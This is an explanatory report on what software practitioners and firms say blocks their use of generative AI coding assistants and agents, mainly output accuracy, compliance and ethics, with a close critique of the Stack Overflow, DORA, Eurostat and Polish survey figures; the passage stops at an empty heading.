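# Barriers to Using Generative AI in Company Software Teams: Accuracy, Compliance and Ethical Concerns Reported by Practitioners

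## What the tools do and what counts as a barrier

Generative AI tools for software development write, explain and change code in response to what a person types. They run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and published code to predict what should come next. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), from Google Cloud's yearly study of software teams, concluded that the central question for technology leaders was no longer whether to adopt AI but how to get value from it. Teams that use the tools every day still report barriers to relying on them: output they cannot trust unchecked, legal and regulatory constraints, and ethical worries.

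### How a change reaches the customer

A company keeps a product's code in a repository, a shared store that holds every earlier version and a record of who changed what. Suppose an online shop wants its checkout page to show a delivery date. A developer creates a branch, a separate working copy of the code, writes the change there and saves it as a series of commits (recorded steps, each with a short message). The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Colleagues read the altered lines, comment on them and often ask for corrections. *About pull requests*, a guide from the widely used code-hosting site GitHub, describes the purpose of this process as catching problems before they reach the main branch and keeping a record of what changed and why.

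Teams also check changes automatically. In continuous integration, a server builds the program and runs the team's tests when somebody submits new code. The tests can cover style, security and whether the program works as intended, according to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, and the results appear in the pull request to show reviewers whether the change broke something. Once reviewers approve the change and it passes the required tests, a team member merges it.

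A change in the repository still has to reach production, the live system that customers use. Before it does, it may go through further automated and manual testing, a security review and a formal change-management process. The DORA research programme's *Continuous delivery* advises teams to time each of these steps to find out where work gets stuck. A web shop may finish them in an hour, while a maker of medical devices may need weeks and several signatures.

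Writing the code is therefore only one step in the process. A tool that speeds up that step alone sends more changes into review and testing without making reviewers read faster.

### Assistants and agents

A coding assistant is a generative AI tool that suggests or explains code while a developer writes it. The developer's editor selects some of the surrounding code and sends it to the model, which receives no other context. The model returns a suggestion, and the developer accepts, changes or ignores it.

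A coding agent carries out a whole task in several steps. Given an instruction such as "correct the rounding in the invoice total", the model uses other programs to search the repository, open and edit files, and run the tests, then reads the error messages and tries again. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes this access to tools as a key difference between agents and assistants, because it lets the agent find its own context as it works. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Codex* (2025), the Codex agent usually takes between 1 and 30 minutes per task, works in an isolated copy of the code, and returns the finished change with logs and test results.

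The two kinds of tool are used at different stages of software delivery. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the company's own products divide the work, and other vendors' products do so similarly.

| Step | With a coding assistant | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | The developer writes; the tool suggests lines or functions | The agent edits the files after a written instruction |
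| First round of tests | The developer runs them and fixes what fails | The agent runs them and tries to fix what fails |
| Proposing the change | The developer creates the branch, writes the commit messages and opens the pull request | The agent does this work; a person can choose when to open the pull request |
| Review | A colleague reads code that its author has already seen | A person reads code that perhaps nobody has seen |
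| Merge and release | People approve, with automated checks | The same, unless the company has given the agent more authority |

Code review changes the most when a team moves from assistants to agents. Generated code here means code that either kind of tool wrote wholly or mostly. If it came from an assistant, a developer has at least seen it before review, but the reviewer may be the first person to read an agent's code. *Agentic Education* (2026), a paper on teaching people to use such tools, describes the developer's role as having shifted "from driver to reviewer". When OpenAI launched Codex, it told users that it was still essential to manually review everything the agent wrote.

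Verification cost is the time and skill it takes to check output before anyone can use it. This work can also fall to people other than those who asked for the code. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), a news report on a survey by the software company Atlassian, notes that engineering leaders report spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do.

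The same product can be both an assistant and an agent. GitHub Copilot began as an assistant and now also has an agent mode, as does Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Researchers have therefore tried grading the degree of autonomy instead. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) borrows the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It compares ordinary autocomplete to cruise control, and a tool that writes a whole function from a description to a car that steers and controls its own speed while the driver must keep watching. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) uses six levels to grade how a team uses an agent, based on what the agent may do without permission and what a human must still approve. ("Vibe coding" is slang for letting the tool write the software with little or no supervision.) A company can use one product at several of these levels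 on the same day, so researchers learn little about which steps are automated when a developer reports using Copilot.

### From completing lines to finishing tasks

When GitHub (2021) opened a limited preview of Copilot in June of that year, it advertised a tool that suggested "whole lines or entire functions". Simpler autocomplete tools already existed, and Copilot made the version built on large language models popular. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and let people ask for code in plain language. In November 2024 the Model Context Protocol gave agents a common way to reach outside tools, and during 2025 agents that edit files, run tests and propose pull requests became ordinary commercial products. Their output is already large: Li and colleagues, whose count *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites, documented more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents had written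 over six months. By autumn 2026, among respondents to the Stack Overflow developer survey who use coding assistants or agents, 73% used them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). (Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers.)

The tools have changed quickly, which affects how to read the evidence. Studies from 2022 or 2023 usually concern tools that completed lines or answered questions in a chat window. The error rates they report may be far off for an agent that can run tests and correct itself. Complaints stay relevant longer, since reviewers who distrust code that nobody has read now face, if anything, more of it.

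### Accuracy, compliance and ethics

Output accuracy is whether what the tool produces is correct, secure and does what the user asked. In a common failure, a developer asks for code that reads a spreadsheet and gets back twenty lines that call a software library (a ready-made package of code) that does not exist. This is a hallucination, or plausible output that is false. An invented library is fairly harmless, since the program usually fails the first time anyone runs it. Code that calculates sales tax correctly for every country but one is worse, because it runs, it passes the tests unless they cover that country, and finding the mistake takes someone who knows the tax rules. Checking twenty lines of generated code can take more work than writing them.

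Compliance barriers come from law, regulation and contracts. For example, a developer trying to fix a bug might paste a log file containing customers' names and addresses into a public chatbot. The company may then have broken data-protection law, even if the chatbot's answer was correct. This may also be shadow use, which means using AI tools at work without the employer's approval, and managers may not learn of it.

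Auditors and customers raise a related problem when they ask how a piece of code came to be in the product. They are asking about its provenance, the record of where the code came from and who or what wrote and approved it. GitHub, which sells a cloud agent, says the agent leaves commits and logs for each step, whereas decisions a developer makes while working with an assistant in the editor are recorded only if they end up in a commit. The agent's logs can show which tool wrote a function and who merged it, but not whether the model reproduced the function from someone's published project, which a lawyer worried about copyright would want to know.

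Ethical concerns are about what is fair or responsible, whether or not a law applies. For example, a team leader might give all the small repairs to an agent and notice a few months later that the two trainees, who used to learn the code base by making those repairs, have little to do. The repairs are fine and nobody has broken a rule, but the trainees have lost a way to learn. Practitioners also ask who is responsible for mistakes in code that no person wrote, and whether programmers whose published work trained the models deserve credit or payment.

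The groups overlap, and researchers cannot always separate them afterwards. Copying from a published project is a legal risk to the company, and some developers also consider it a wrong done to the author. Insecure code is an accuracy problem and a leak of customer data is a compliance problem, but questionnaires tend to combine them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents to the 2025 Stack Overflow survey agreed that they had concerns about "security and data privacy" when using agents, a figure that cannot be divided between the two problems.

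### Four meanings of "barrier"

An implementation barrier is anything that stops, delays or limits the use of a tool in an organisation, including limits on how much existing users rely on it. The definition is broad because practitioners use the word "barrier" broadly, and it covers four different situations.

Sometimes a barrier is a reason for not adopting the tools. For example, an insurer might buy no coding tools because its lawyers cannot agree on who would be liable for a fault. This is the plainest sense of the word, but the least common situation now that nearly all software teams use the tools. A survey that reaches only users will miss it.

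Far more often, "barrier" refers to a complaint by people who use the tools anyway. In a poll described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust in the results was the top "barrier" to learning with AI, and 38% of daily users named it. These users may spend an hour a day checking results because they distrust them, which is a serious matter for their employer. But the percentage measures dissatisfaction, not the share of developers who avoid AI because they distrust it.

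In a third situation, people limit which tasks they hand over to the tools. Respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey who develop with AI mostly use it to write code in areas they know well and to find bugs, and far fewer use it to release, run or repair live systems. When the survey asked about trust, the most common answer was that respondents trust the output when they can easily verify it (Stack Overflow, 2026). Ease of checking seems to explain much of this pattern, with people delegating tasks whose output is easy to check and doing the rest themselves.

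A company can also formally prohibit a tool, either in a policy or by blocking it in its systems. On GitHub's business plans, an administrator must turn on the cloud agent before anyone can use it, and a repository's owner can opt out. A team can even block the agent by accident, for example with an old rule, written without AI in mind, that only certain people may commit code.

The same worry, such as that generated code is insecure, can lie behind any of the four. It might lead one firm to buy nothing, another to ban agents from its payment system, and a third to do nothing while its developers complain. Better tests might satisfy those developers but would not remove a rule that a regulator requires. Where a firm prohibits the tools, some developers use them anyway, which is known as shadow use. Developers can also be under pressure to use AI, and the DORA research programme's *Survey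 Questions* includes a question on how far respondents feel that using it at work is mandatory. A developer under that pressure may have every complaint on the list and still count as an adopter.

### The kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence on these barriers is self-reported, meaning it consists of what people say about themselves rather than measurements. Developers' own accounts are the only way to learn what they worry about, but poor evidence of whether the worries are justified. The Our World in Data page *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits its survey respondents mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so they are not a random sample. It adds that the question about AI changed in 2026 from use in the "development process" to use in one's "role at work", so some of any rise between 2025 and 2026 may come from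 the wording.

Five kinds of evidence bear on the barriers:

- Surveys of developers and of companies, along with official statistics, show how common a practice or an opinion is among those who answered.
- Interviews and case studies show how an obstacle arises inside a particular company and what people do about it, without showing how many other companies share it.
- Controlled tests show how often generated code is wrong or insecure on tasks that researchers chose, under conditions that other researchers can repeat.
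- Company records and incident reports show what happened to real changes, for instance through the change fail rate, which Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines as the proportion of releases that need immediate repair.
- Legal texts, from statutes and court rulings to the terms of software licences, show what a company must do, whatever its developers believe the rules to be.

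## What developers report in surveys

In a small survey of Polish software workers, inaccurate output was the most common worry about generative AI, followed by regulatory compliance and then ethical concerns (Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski, *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development in the IT Sector*, 2025).

### The Polish pilot

Bonin and colleagues interviewed two senior technical specialists and a software development manager. They built a questionnaire around themes from the interviews, tested it on 12 people and then ran it in Poland, in Polish and English. Of the 96 people who completed it, 28 did not work in IT or in a software development role, which left 68 valid responses. Of these respondents, 94% were men, 81% were between 25 and 44, and 38% worked for micro-enterprises, the smallest class of firm. The survey was still running when the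 paper appeared, and the results are preliminary.

One question listed challenges, barriers and risks of using generative AI. The full ranking, with the number of people behind each percentage, looks like this:

| Challenge, barrier or risk | Share | People (of 67) |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate outputs | 64.2% | 43 |
| Regulatory compliance | 58.2% | 39 |
| Ethical concerns | 52.2% | 35 |
| Risk of data leakage | 44.8% | 30 |
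| Lack of trust in AI | 38.8% | 26 |
| Insufficient data availability | 32.8% | 22 |
| Uncertain return on investment | 28.4% | 19 |
| Resistance to adoption | 23.9% | 16 |
| Limited automation capabilities | 20.9% | 14 |
| Shortage of skilled staff | 20.9% | 14 |
| High operating costs | 17.9% | 12 |
| Inadequate infrastructure | 16.4% | 11 |
| Insufficient AI performance | 10.4% | 7 |

Bonin and colleagues report only percentages, but the headcounts can be calculated from them. The percentages match whole numbers of people only if 67 of the 68 answered the question. 43 out of 67 is 64.2%, but with all 68 the nearest possible values are 63.2% and 64.7%.

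Accuracy therefore leads compliance by four people, and the items would have tied if two of the 43 who ticked accuracy had ticked compliance instead. For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error would be about 11.5 points for accuracy and 11.8 for compliance, so the plausible ranges (roughly 53–76% and 46–70%) overlap heavily. Because the same people answered both items, a better test compares only those who ticked one item and not the other. In the case most favourable to accuracy, there were exactly four such people, and all four ticked accuracy. If each had been equally likely to tick either item, all four would have ticked the same item one time in eight, so chance could easily produce that lead. If there were more such people, divided between the two items, a four-person lead would be even easier to get by chance.

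The broad pattern is more reliable than the finer differences. Accuracy, compliance and ethics were each a concern for about half of the respondents or more, while few complained about costs or infrastructure. Only seven people ticked "insufficient AI performance", the last row of the table, yet 43 ticked "inaccurate outputs". This is odd, since a tool that gives wrong answers would seem to perform insufficiently. Respondents may have taken "performance" to mean speed or power, or they may think the tools are capable but unreliable, which is a reasonable view. The percentages don't show which explanation is right.

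Of the 68 respondents, 66 (97%) used generative AI at work. These figures therefore come almost entirely from people who use the tools despite their complaints, and hardly anyone in the sample could have reported a barrier that prevented use.

Bonin and colleagues also asked about fears for jobs. In their results table, job insecurity has a correlation of .403 with the organisation's current adoption of AI and .549 with "business strategy", a score for how willing the organisation is to invest in AI and prioritise it in future (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their abstract instead gives .549 as the correlation with adoption and describes the relationship as strong. The abstract of their conference version contains the same mismatch. The error is almost certainly in the abstract, because their discussion agrees with the table.

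After the correction, respondents' fears about their jobs were more closely tied to their employers' planned spending on AI than to the AI tools already in use. Squaring the correlations suggests that the investment score accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in job insecurity and the adoption score for roughly 16%. Both figures are shaky because answers to the job-insecurity questions are only moderately consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency, is .605, and researchers usually look for .7). The correlations also do not show the direction of cause and effect, since nervous employees may simply pay more attention to their company's AI plans.

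### Did trust really jump from a third to 87%?

Stack Overflow's yearly survey reaches far more people, with more than 49,000 respondents in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. In 2026, 14,304 respondents answered a question about how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| Answer in 2026 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 6,872 | 48.0% |
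| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

Nearly half of the respondents said their trust in AI depends on being able to check its output easily. This is arguably trust in their own ability to catch mistakes more than trust in the tool. Only one in fifteen would rely on AI for an important decision.

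Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and gets more than 87%, which it calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. Most of the increase is probably due to the answer options changing completely between the two surveys.

Stack Overflow has published three different figures for the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025. In the full results (Stack Overflow, 2025), 32.7% of 33,244 respondents trusted it (3.1% highly and 29.6% somewhat), 45.7% distrusted it (19.6% highly and 26.1% somewhat), and 21.6% did neither. Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40%, and the 2026 results page gives 31%. ADTmag repeated both 29% and 33% in a single article. Stack Overflow does not explain either of the lower figures, though the 29% may be the "somewhat trust" group alone, rounded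 down. The full results include the number of answers and the wording of the question, so 32.7% is the figure to use.

The 2025 survey asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. The 2026 question dropped both the scale and the word "accuracy". Four of its five substantive answers expressed trust with some condition attached, and the fifth was a refusal to trust AI for most tasks. A developer who uses an assistant every day but reads each line before accepting it, because she has found too many mistakes, might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. With the same opinion and habits in 2026, the obvious answer for her is that she trusts the output when she can easily verify it, and Stack Overflow counts her among the 87%.

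A different grouping of the 2026 answers reverses the trend. If trusting AI means relying on it for many tasks, with or without important decisions, then 22.9% of respondents trusted it in 2026, down from 32.7% the year before. This grouping is no more correct than Stack Overflow's, but both fit the data, so the two years' results cannot show whether trust rose or fell.

Answers to another question, whose wording changed much less, suggest that opinion moved only a little. The share of respondents with a favourable view of using AI tools in their work rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026, while the unfavourable share rose from 20.4% to 21.5%. The "very favourable" group grew from 22.9% to 31.6%, but the plain "favourable" option had also been changed to "somewhat favourable", which may have led some contented users to choose "very favourable" instead.

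The respondents also changed between 2025 and 2026. Fewer than half as many people answered the trust question. The share who worked alone, as freelancers or sole proprietors, rose from 3.9% to 10.5%, and they have no legal department to stop them from using AI tools. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow also dropped the question that identified professional developers, so anyone comparing professionals across the two years has to substitute people who write code as a primary part of their job.

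### Complaints, bans and tasks people keep for themselves

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey included a question about frustrations that gives more detail on accuracy than its trust question. Of 31,476 respondents, 66.0% picked AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% picked the extra time it takes to debug generated code. Stack Overflow swapped these two figures in its blog post, so anyone quoting them should use the results page.

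More experienced developers were slightly more wary, with 20.7% of those with more than ten years of experience highly distrusting the accuracy of AI output, against 17.5% of those in their first five years. Differences between countries were much larger. Among the ten countries with the most respondents, trust ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany, with Poland at 26%, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). A ranking of worries from one country, such as the one from the Polish pilot, may therefore look quite different elsewhere.

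In the 2025 survey, 87% of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of the information provided by AI agents, including coding agents. Only 31% of respondents used agents at work at the time, so most of those who were concerned did not use them at work. Stack Overflow reported that by 2026, 66% of the AI users in the survey used coding agents, so the 2025 answers are a poor guide to what those people think now.

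In the same set of questions, 28.2% of respondents agreed that strict rules from their company's IT or security teams kept them from using AI agents, 41.2% disagreed and the rest were neutral. This is one of the few direct measures of formal prohibition, and it suggests that in 2025 more than a quarter of respondents faced something close to a ban on agents, although most of them could presumably still use an assistant. A larger share, 53.3%, agreed that the price of some agent platforms was a barrier.

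Developers also choose not to use AI for some tasks. Stack Overflow reported that 76% of developers did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, meaning the release of software and the running of live systems. That percentage is based only on the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one of the listed tasks, so it leaves out everyone who was open to using it for all of them. Adding up the answers in all five columns, from "mostly AI" to "don't plan to", gives about 29,700 people who answered for deployment. About 65% of them, still a clear majority, had no plans to use AI there.

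More frequent users seem to worry less. In the Stack Overflow poll, 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Practice may build trust, or people who distrust the tools may use them less often. The poll does not distinguish between these explanations.

### What people mention without a list

All of these percentages come from questions with preset answers. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) instead asked practitioners to describe in their own words the challenges they met in each activity for which they used AI. Between May and November 2025, the researchers collected 204 usable responses from 38 countries. They recruited through their own professional networks and approached at most two people per organisation. They then sorted the answers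 into categories and resolved disagreements by discussion.

Accuracy was again the most common concern, with 47.7% of the 130 people whose answers were counted mentioning incorrect output, including hallucinations such as database queries with keywords that do not exist in the database. Respondents also mentioned the difficulty of writing good instructions for the tool (31.5%), the work of reviewing and validating its output (25.9%) and output that was usable but poor (15.4%). Only 4.7% reported no challenge.

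Legal and audit compliance came to 2.3% (three people), data privacy to 2.3%, security to 3.9%, and copyright and intellectual property to 1.6%. In the Polish pilot, 58.2% had ticked regulatory compliance and 44.8% data leakage. Giray and colleagues count the respondents who raised such worries elsewhere in the questionnaire. Three non-users gave privacy, ethics or copyright as a reason for not using generative AI, four users named them as challenges, and 12 more people mentioned them in a final question about anything else that mattered, for a total of 19 out of 204 people (9%).

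The two surveys differ in more than whether respondents chose from a list or filled in an empty box. All the Polish respondents work under EU law, while respondents in the larger study live in countries as different as Brazil, Japan and Jordan. Giray and colleagues also asked about particular activities, such as coding or testing, and someone recalling a test-writing session is more likely to remember a wrong answer than a regulation. Still, a fall from 58% to 2% is very large, and the list probably explains much of it, since many people will agree that compliance is a problem when they see the word, but few think of it unprompted when describing their own work.

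Compliance still matters, since a rule against sending customer data to an outside service can stop a project even if no developer complains about it. But the 58.2% probably measures how many people recognise the issue, not how many have their work delayed by it.

Giray and colleagues report very narrow confidence intervals for their percentages, such as 47.42% to 47.98% for incorrect output. They calculated these by bootstrapping, in which a computer drew 1,000 new samples from the original answers and recalculated the result for each. Intervals this narrow measure the uncertainty in the average of those 1,000 results. The ordinary margin of error for a random sample of 130 people would be about 8.6 percentage points either way. The researchers warn that their intervals do not describe software workers in general.

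Giray and colleagues also surveyed people who do not use the tools, whom most surveys miss. About a fifth of respondents were non-users, and 38 of them gave reasons. The most common was a lack of skills or time (23.3%), followed by having no need for the tools (21.3%) and finding them not good enough (18.8%). Security concerns accounted for 13.3%, and restrictions from regulation or company policy for 10.4%. The order of these reasons means little, since 10.4% of 38 is about four people. The fact that so few non-users blamed the output is more informative. Giray and colleagues contrast this with a survey that Liang and colleagues ran in January 2023, in which the main reasons for non-use were that the tools did not produce what was needed (54%) and were hard to control (48%). Better tools or different samples could explain the change.

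In the study by Giray and colleagues, 71% of non-users worked for organisations that offered no support for generative AI, such as access to tools or training, while 74% of users received support. The survey cannot show whether support leads people to use the tools or whether employers start to offer it once their staff are using them.

### Three narrower groups

*The State of Generative AI in Software Development* (Gurgul, Gubela and Lessmann, 2026) combines a literature review with a survey of 65 people, conducted between 31 December 2025 and 19 January 2026. The respondents were mostly young and from German-speaking countries, and only 30 were professional software developers, since the survey was also open to students and interns. In response to open questions about risks, respondents most often mentioned uncritical adoption of generated code, loss of deep technical understanding, and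 data protection and security.

Two of these worries are about people, and the Polish list has no separate item for either. Respondents warned of "blind copying", of code that looks correct but contains hidden logical flaws, and of developers who stop learning because they leave the thinking to the tool. If they are right, accuracy problems become more serious, because the people who should catch mistakes gradually lose the ability to do so.

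The respondents' concern about data protection is consistent with the tools they use. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 77%, and 48% used GitHub Copilot, so many respondents work at least partly in a browser, outside their development software. Anything they paste there leaves the company's systems. About 40% said their company had official tools and a formal AI policy, another 26% had informal recommendations, and only a few worked where the tools were forbidden.

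Gurgul and colleagues reviewed 63 publications, including academic papers and consulting firms' reports, selected from 959,044 search hits. The risks these publications describe are similar to those their respondents named. Short-term risks include unreliable output, weak quality control and security holes, while longer-term risks include lost skills, dependence on particular vendors and technical debt, which means shortcuts in code that make later changes more expensive. The review shows which problems researchers discuss, but not how common they are.

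*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) reports a survey, begun in May 2025, of 57 coding assistant users inside one technology company. The group was unusual, with 30% in finance and operations, 25% in software and 25% in research, and 42% had more than 20 years of experience. In total, 88% felt more productive, and 42 of the 57 said the tools had transformed the way they worked.

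The 13 people who reported little or no gain gave several reasons. The assistant could write standard code but not the custom logic they needed. Its code contained errors, omitted important features or ignored the conventions of the existing code. Describing the task in enough detail to get good code was no easier than writing the code by hand. These reasons all concern accuracy in the broad sense, or the effort needed to achieve it, and none of the 13 is recorded as blaming compliance. Elsewhere in the study, company policy restricted some developers' use of assistants, while others used them extensively in personal projects.

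Although most users were satisfied, many kept only between a quarter and a half of the code the assistant generated. Respondents told Vukovic and colleagues that an ideal assistant would indicate how confident it was instead of being "confidently incorrect". For the longer term, they asked for tools that account for the security and compliance rules of different regions, evidently because they did not want to have to remember those rules themselves.

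The team also reviewed 35 earlier user surveys, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found recurring gaps. The surveys mainly covered ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and none focused specifically on agents. Most dealt with immediate productivity, and only four covered quality assurance. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 17,420, but few surveys drew on several industries or regions. The surveys' findings could agree simply because similar people answered similar questions.

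### Trust and stability in the DORA research programme

The DORA research programme surveys people who build and run software about themselves and their teams. In its 2025 report, 30% of respondents had little or no trust in the code AI produces. According to Giray and colleagues, more than 80% thought AI had made them more productive, and 59% saw better code quality while 10% saw worse. Some respondents evidently found AI useful even though they distrusted its code.

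The programme's finding on stability is more worrying for companies. Teams that used more AI tended to deliver changes faster but less stably, meaning that more releases went wrong or needed unplanned repair. This fits the concern in the previous section that more code reaches review and testing than people can check. Individual satisfaction is therefore an incomplete guide to the effects of AI, since a developer who finishes a change in half the time may never see the repair a colleague makes a week later.

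The DORA research programme's delivery figures come from survey answers. Respondents estimate how often their releases fail, and the analysts look for a statistical relationship between those estimates and AI use. Such a relationship may not mean that AI causes failures, because teams under heavy pressure might both adopt more AI and have more failed releases. For some of its questions on AI, DORA asks respondents to think of the main application or service they work on, which is sensible but leaves out their other work. Someone who maintains a payment system and also writes small internal scripts will describe the payment system, even if almost all of the AI-generated code goes into the scripts.

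### What such surveys cannot show

Nobody has a complete list of the world's software developers to sample from at random, so every survey here relies on people who happened to see it and chose to answer. Stack Overflow recruits mainly among its own readers, while Giray et al. and Gurgul et al. started from their own contacts. Thirty thousand answers make the random error tiny, but if keen AI users are more likely to fill in a questionnaire that is largely about AI, they will be over-represented however many people respond.

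Weighting can reduce sampling bias a little. JetBrains, which makes programming tools and runs a large yearly survey of developers, gives some answers more weight than others to bring its sample closer to the real population. *Developer Ecosystem 2025 methodology* (2025) explains that JetBrains also multiplied the share of one group of respondents by 0.9 that year, and JetBrains says that unexpected fluctuations may remain. This kind of correction requires a good estimate of how over-represented the group is. It also cannot account for people who never answered, such as developers whose employers block AI tools and who see no point in a survey about them.

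Self-reported productivity gains are also hard to verify. Around 95% of the users in the study by Giray and colleagues believed that AI shortened their work, and 43% thought it cut an eight-hour task to four hours. Yet 58% of those who answered a question about measurement used no objective metric for size, productivity or quality, so their impressions may be right but can't be checked against records. Giray and colleagues warn that such estimates may be optimistic, and cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

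The same caution applies to complaints. Someone who remembers one infuriating afternoon with a library the tool invented may tick "inaccurate outputs" even if the tool was right on the other 19 working days of the month. A developer who accepts insecure code without noticing won't report it. Surveys are therefore better at detecting errors that annoy people than errors that go unseen, and the unseen ones may cost a company more. Ticked boxes also don't show how much time a problem takes. In a survey by Afroz and colleagues, cited by Giray and colleagues, 84.3% of frequent users said that generative AI did not reduce the time they spent on review. This comes closer to measuring the time spent on verification than any of the rankings, but it doesn't give the number of hours.

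The options a survey lists partly determine how barriers rank. The Polish questionnaire offered 13 items, none of which mentions the time needed to check output or the difficulty of writing good instructions. Those were the second and third most common complaints when Giray and colleagues let people answer in their own words. Stack Overflow's list of frustrations has nothing about law, licences or company policy, so respondents could raise compliance only through the "other" box. Inaccurate output ranks first both with and without a list, which is good reason to believe it really is the most common complaint. The rank of compliance is much less certain, because it comes second when it is on the list and almost disappears when people have to think of it themselves.

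Developers may also be the wrong people to ask about compliance. About 20% of respondents to the survey by Gurgul and colleagues did not know of any AI policy at their company, though one may have existed. Such a developer could truthfully report that regulation has never slowed her down, even if the company's lawyers spent months on a contract that determines which tools she may use.

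## What companies report in surveys and official statistics

When official surveys ask firms why they don't use AI, firms usually answer that they see no use for it or have nobody who knows how to use it. Legal uncertainty and data protection come next, and ethics usually ranks lower. The European and British surveys do not include output accuracy, the most common complaint among developers, among the reasons firms can choose.

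### Why European firms decide against AI

The largest source is a yearly EU survey of about 157,000 enterprises with ten or more employees. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports the results in *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), and AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) summarises them. In 2025, 20% of the firms used at least one AI technology. Among firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, 70.3% cited a lack of relevant skills.

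A press release from Austria's statistics office, Statistik Austria (2026), reports a figure of 10% for lack of expertise from the same survey. The figures differ because the 70% is a share of the firms that considered AI and decided against it, while the 10% is a share of all firms that don't use AI, most of which never considered it.

| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Share of firms that considered it | Share of all non-users |
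|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 10% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 8% |
| Data protection concerns | 52.7% | 7% |
| Lack of suitable data | about 40% | 6% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | about 40% | 6% |
| Cost | 38.4% | 5% |
| Ethical concerns | about 20% | 3% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 3% |
| Never considered AI | – | 86% |

Firms could give several reasons. The approximate figures are the shares in the last column divided by the 14% of non-users that had considered AI. The 70% is based on a group that makes up 11.1% of all enterprises the survey covers, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*.

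People who quote these figures easily mix up which firms they cover. Statistik Austria writes that 15% of Austrian firms considering AI lack expertise, but its table gives 15% as a share of all non-users. Since 23% of Austrian non-users had considered AI, the share among those firms is about 65%. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) points out that only 2% of medium-sized firms call AI useless and concludes that most firms see it as potentially useful. But most non-users never considered AI, and the survey does not record whether they think it is useful.

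The same problem makes the countries that use AI most appear to face the most barriers. In Denmark, 15.4% of medium-sized firms cite a lack of expertise, the highest share in the EU, although Denmark also has the highest share of firms using AI. Markeviciute attributes this to Danish self-criticism. A simpler explanation is that more Danish firms have considered AI, so more of them have a reason to give. Every reason in the table is also more common among Austrian non-users than among EU non-users, largely because more Austrian firms have considered AI.

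Compliance concerns are common among firms that considered AI, with more than half citing legal uncertainty and more than half citing data protection. Large firms cite data protection more often than medium-sized ones. Among companies with over 250 employees, 9.3% cite it, nearly as many as the 10.3% that cite a lack of expertise. Among medium-sized firms, 8.0% cite data protection and 10.5% cite a lack of expertise. Firms answered in the first half of 2025, more than a year before most of the EU's AI Act was due to apply, so some of the legal uncertainty may have concerned rules that did not yet apply.

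Among firms that had considered AI, the share citing data protection as a barrier rose from 48.8% to 52.7% between 2024 and 2025, while the share calling AI useless fell from 20.7% to 17.8%. Two years are too few to establish a trend. In Bulgaria, the share citing a lack of expertise rose from 61.6% to 72.7% in one year, but fewer than 5% of Bulgarian firms had considered AI, so a few answers could change the figure substantially.

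These statistics provide very little information about software teams. Only 8% of Polish firms used AI in 2025, while nearly everyone in the Polish pilot used generative AI at work. Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that 62% of information and communication businesses use AI, compared with 17% in manufacturing.

"AI" in these surveys also covers far more than coding tools. *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026), from Germany's statistics office Destatis, includes speech recognition, image recognition and machines that move on their own. In 2026, 37% of German firms used AI, and 35% of those used it to generate language, a category that includes program code. That is about 13% of all firms, and many of them will be using it to write emails. A furniture maker that turned down a camera system for spotting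 cracked boards counts the same in the statistics as a software company that turned down a coding agent.

A study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) surveyed a slightly wider group that included firms that use AI only sparingly. Lack of skills was again the top barrier, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Ethics ranked higher than it did in the Eurostat data.

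### The British and American figures

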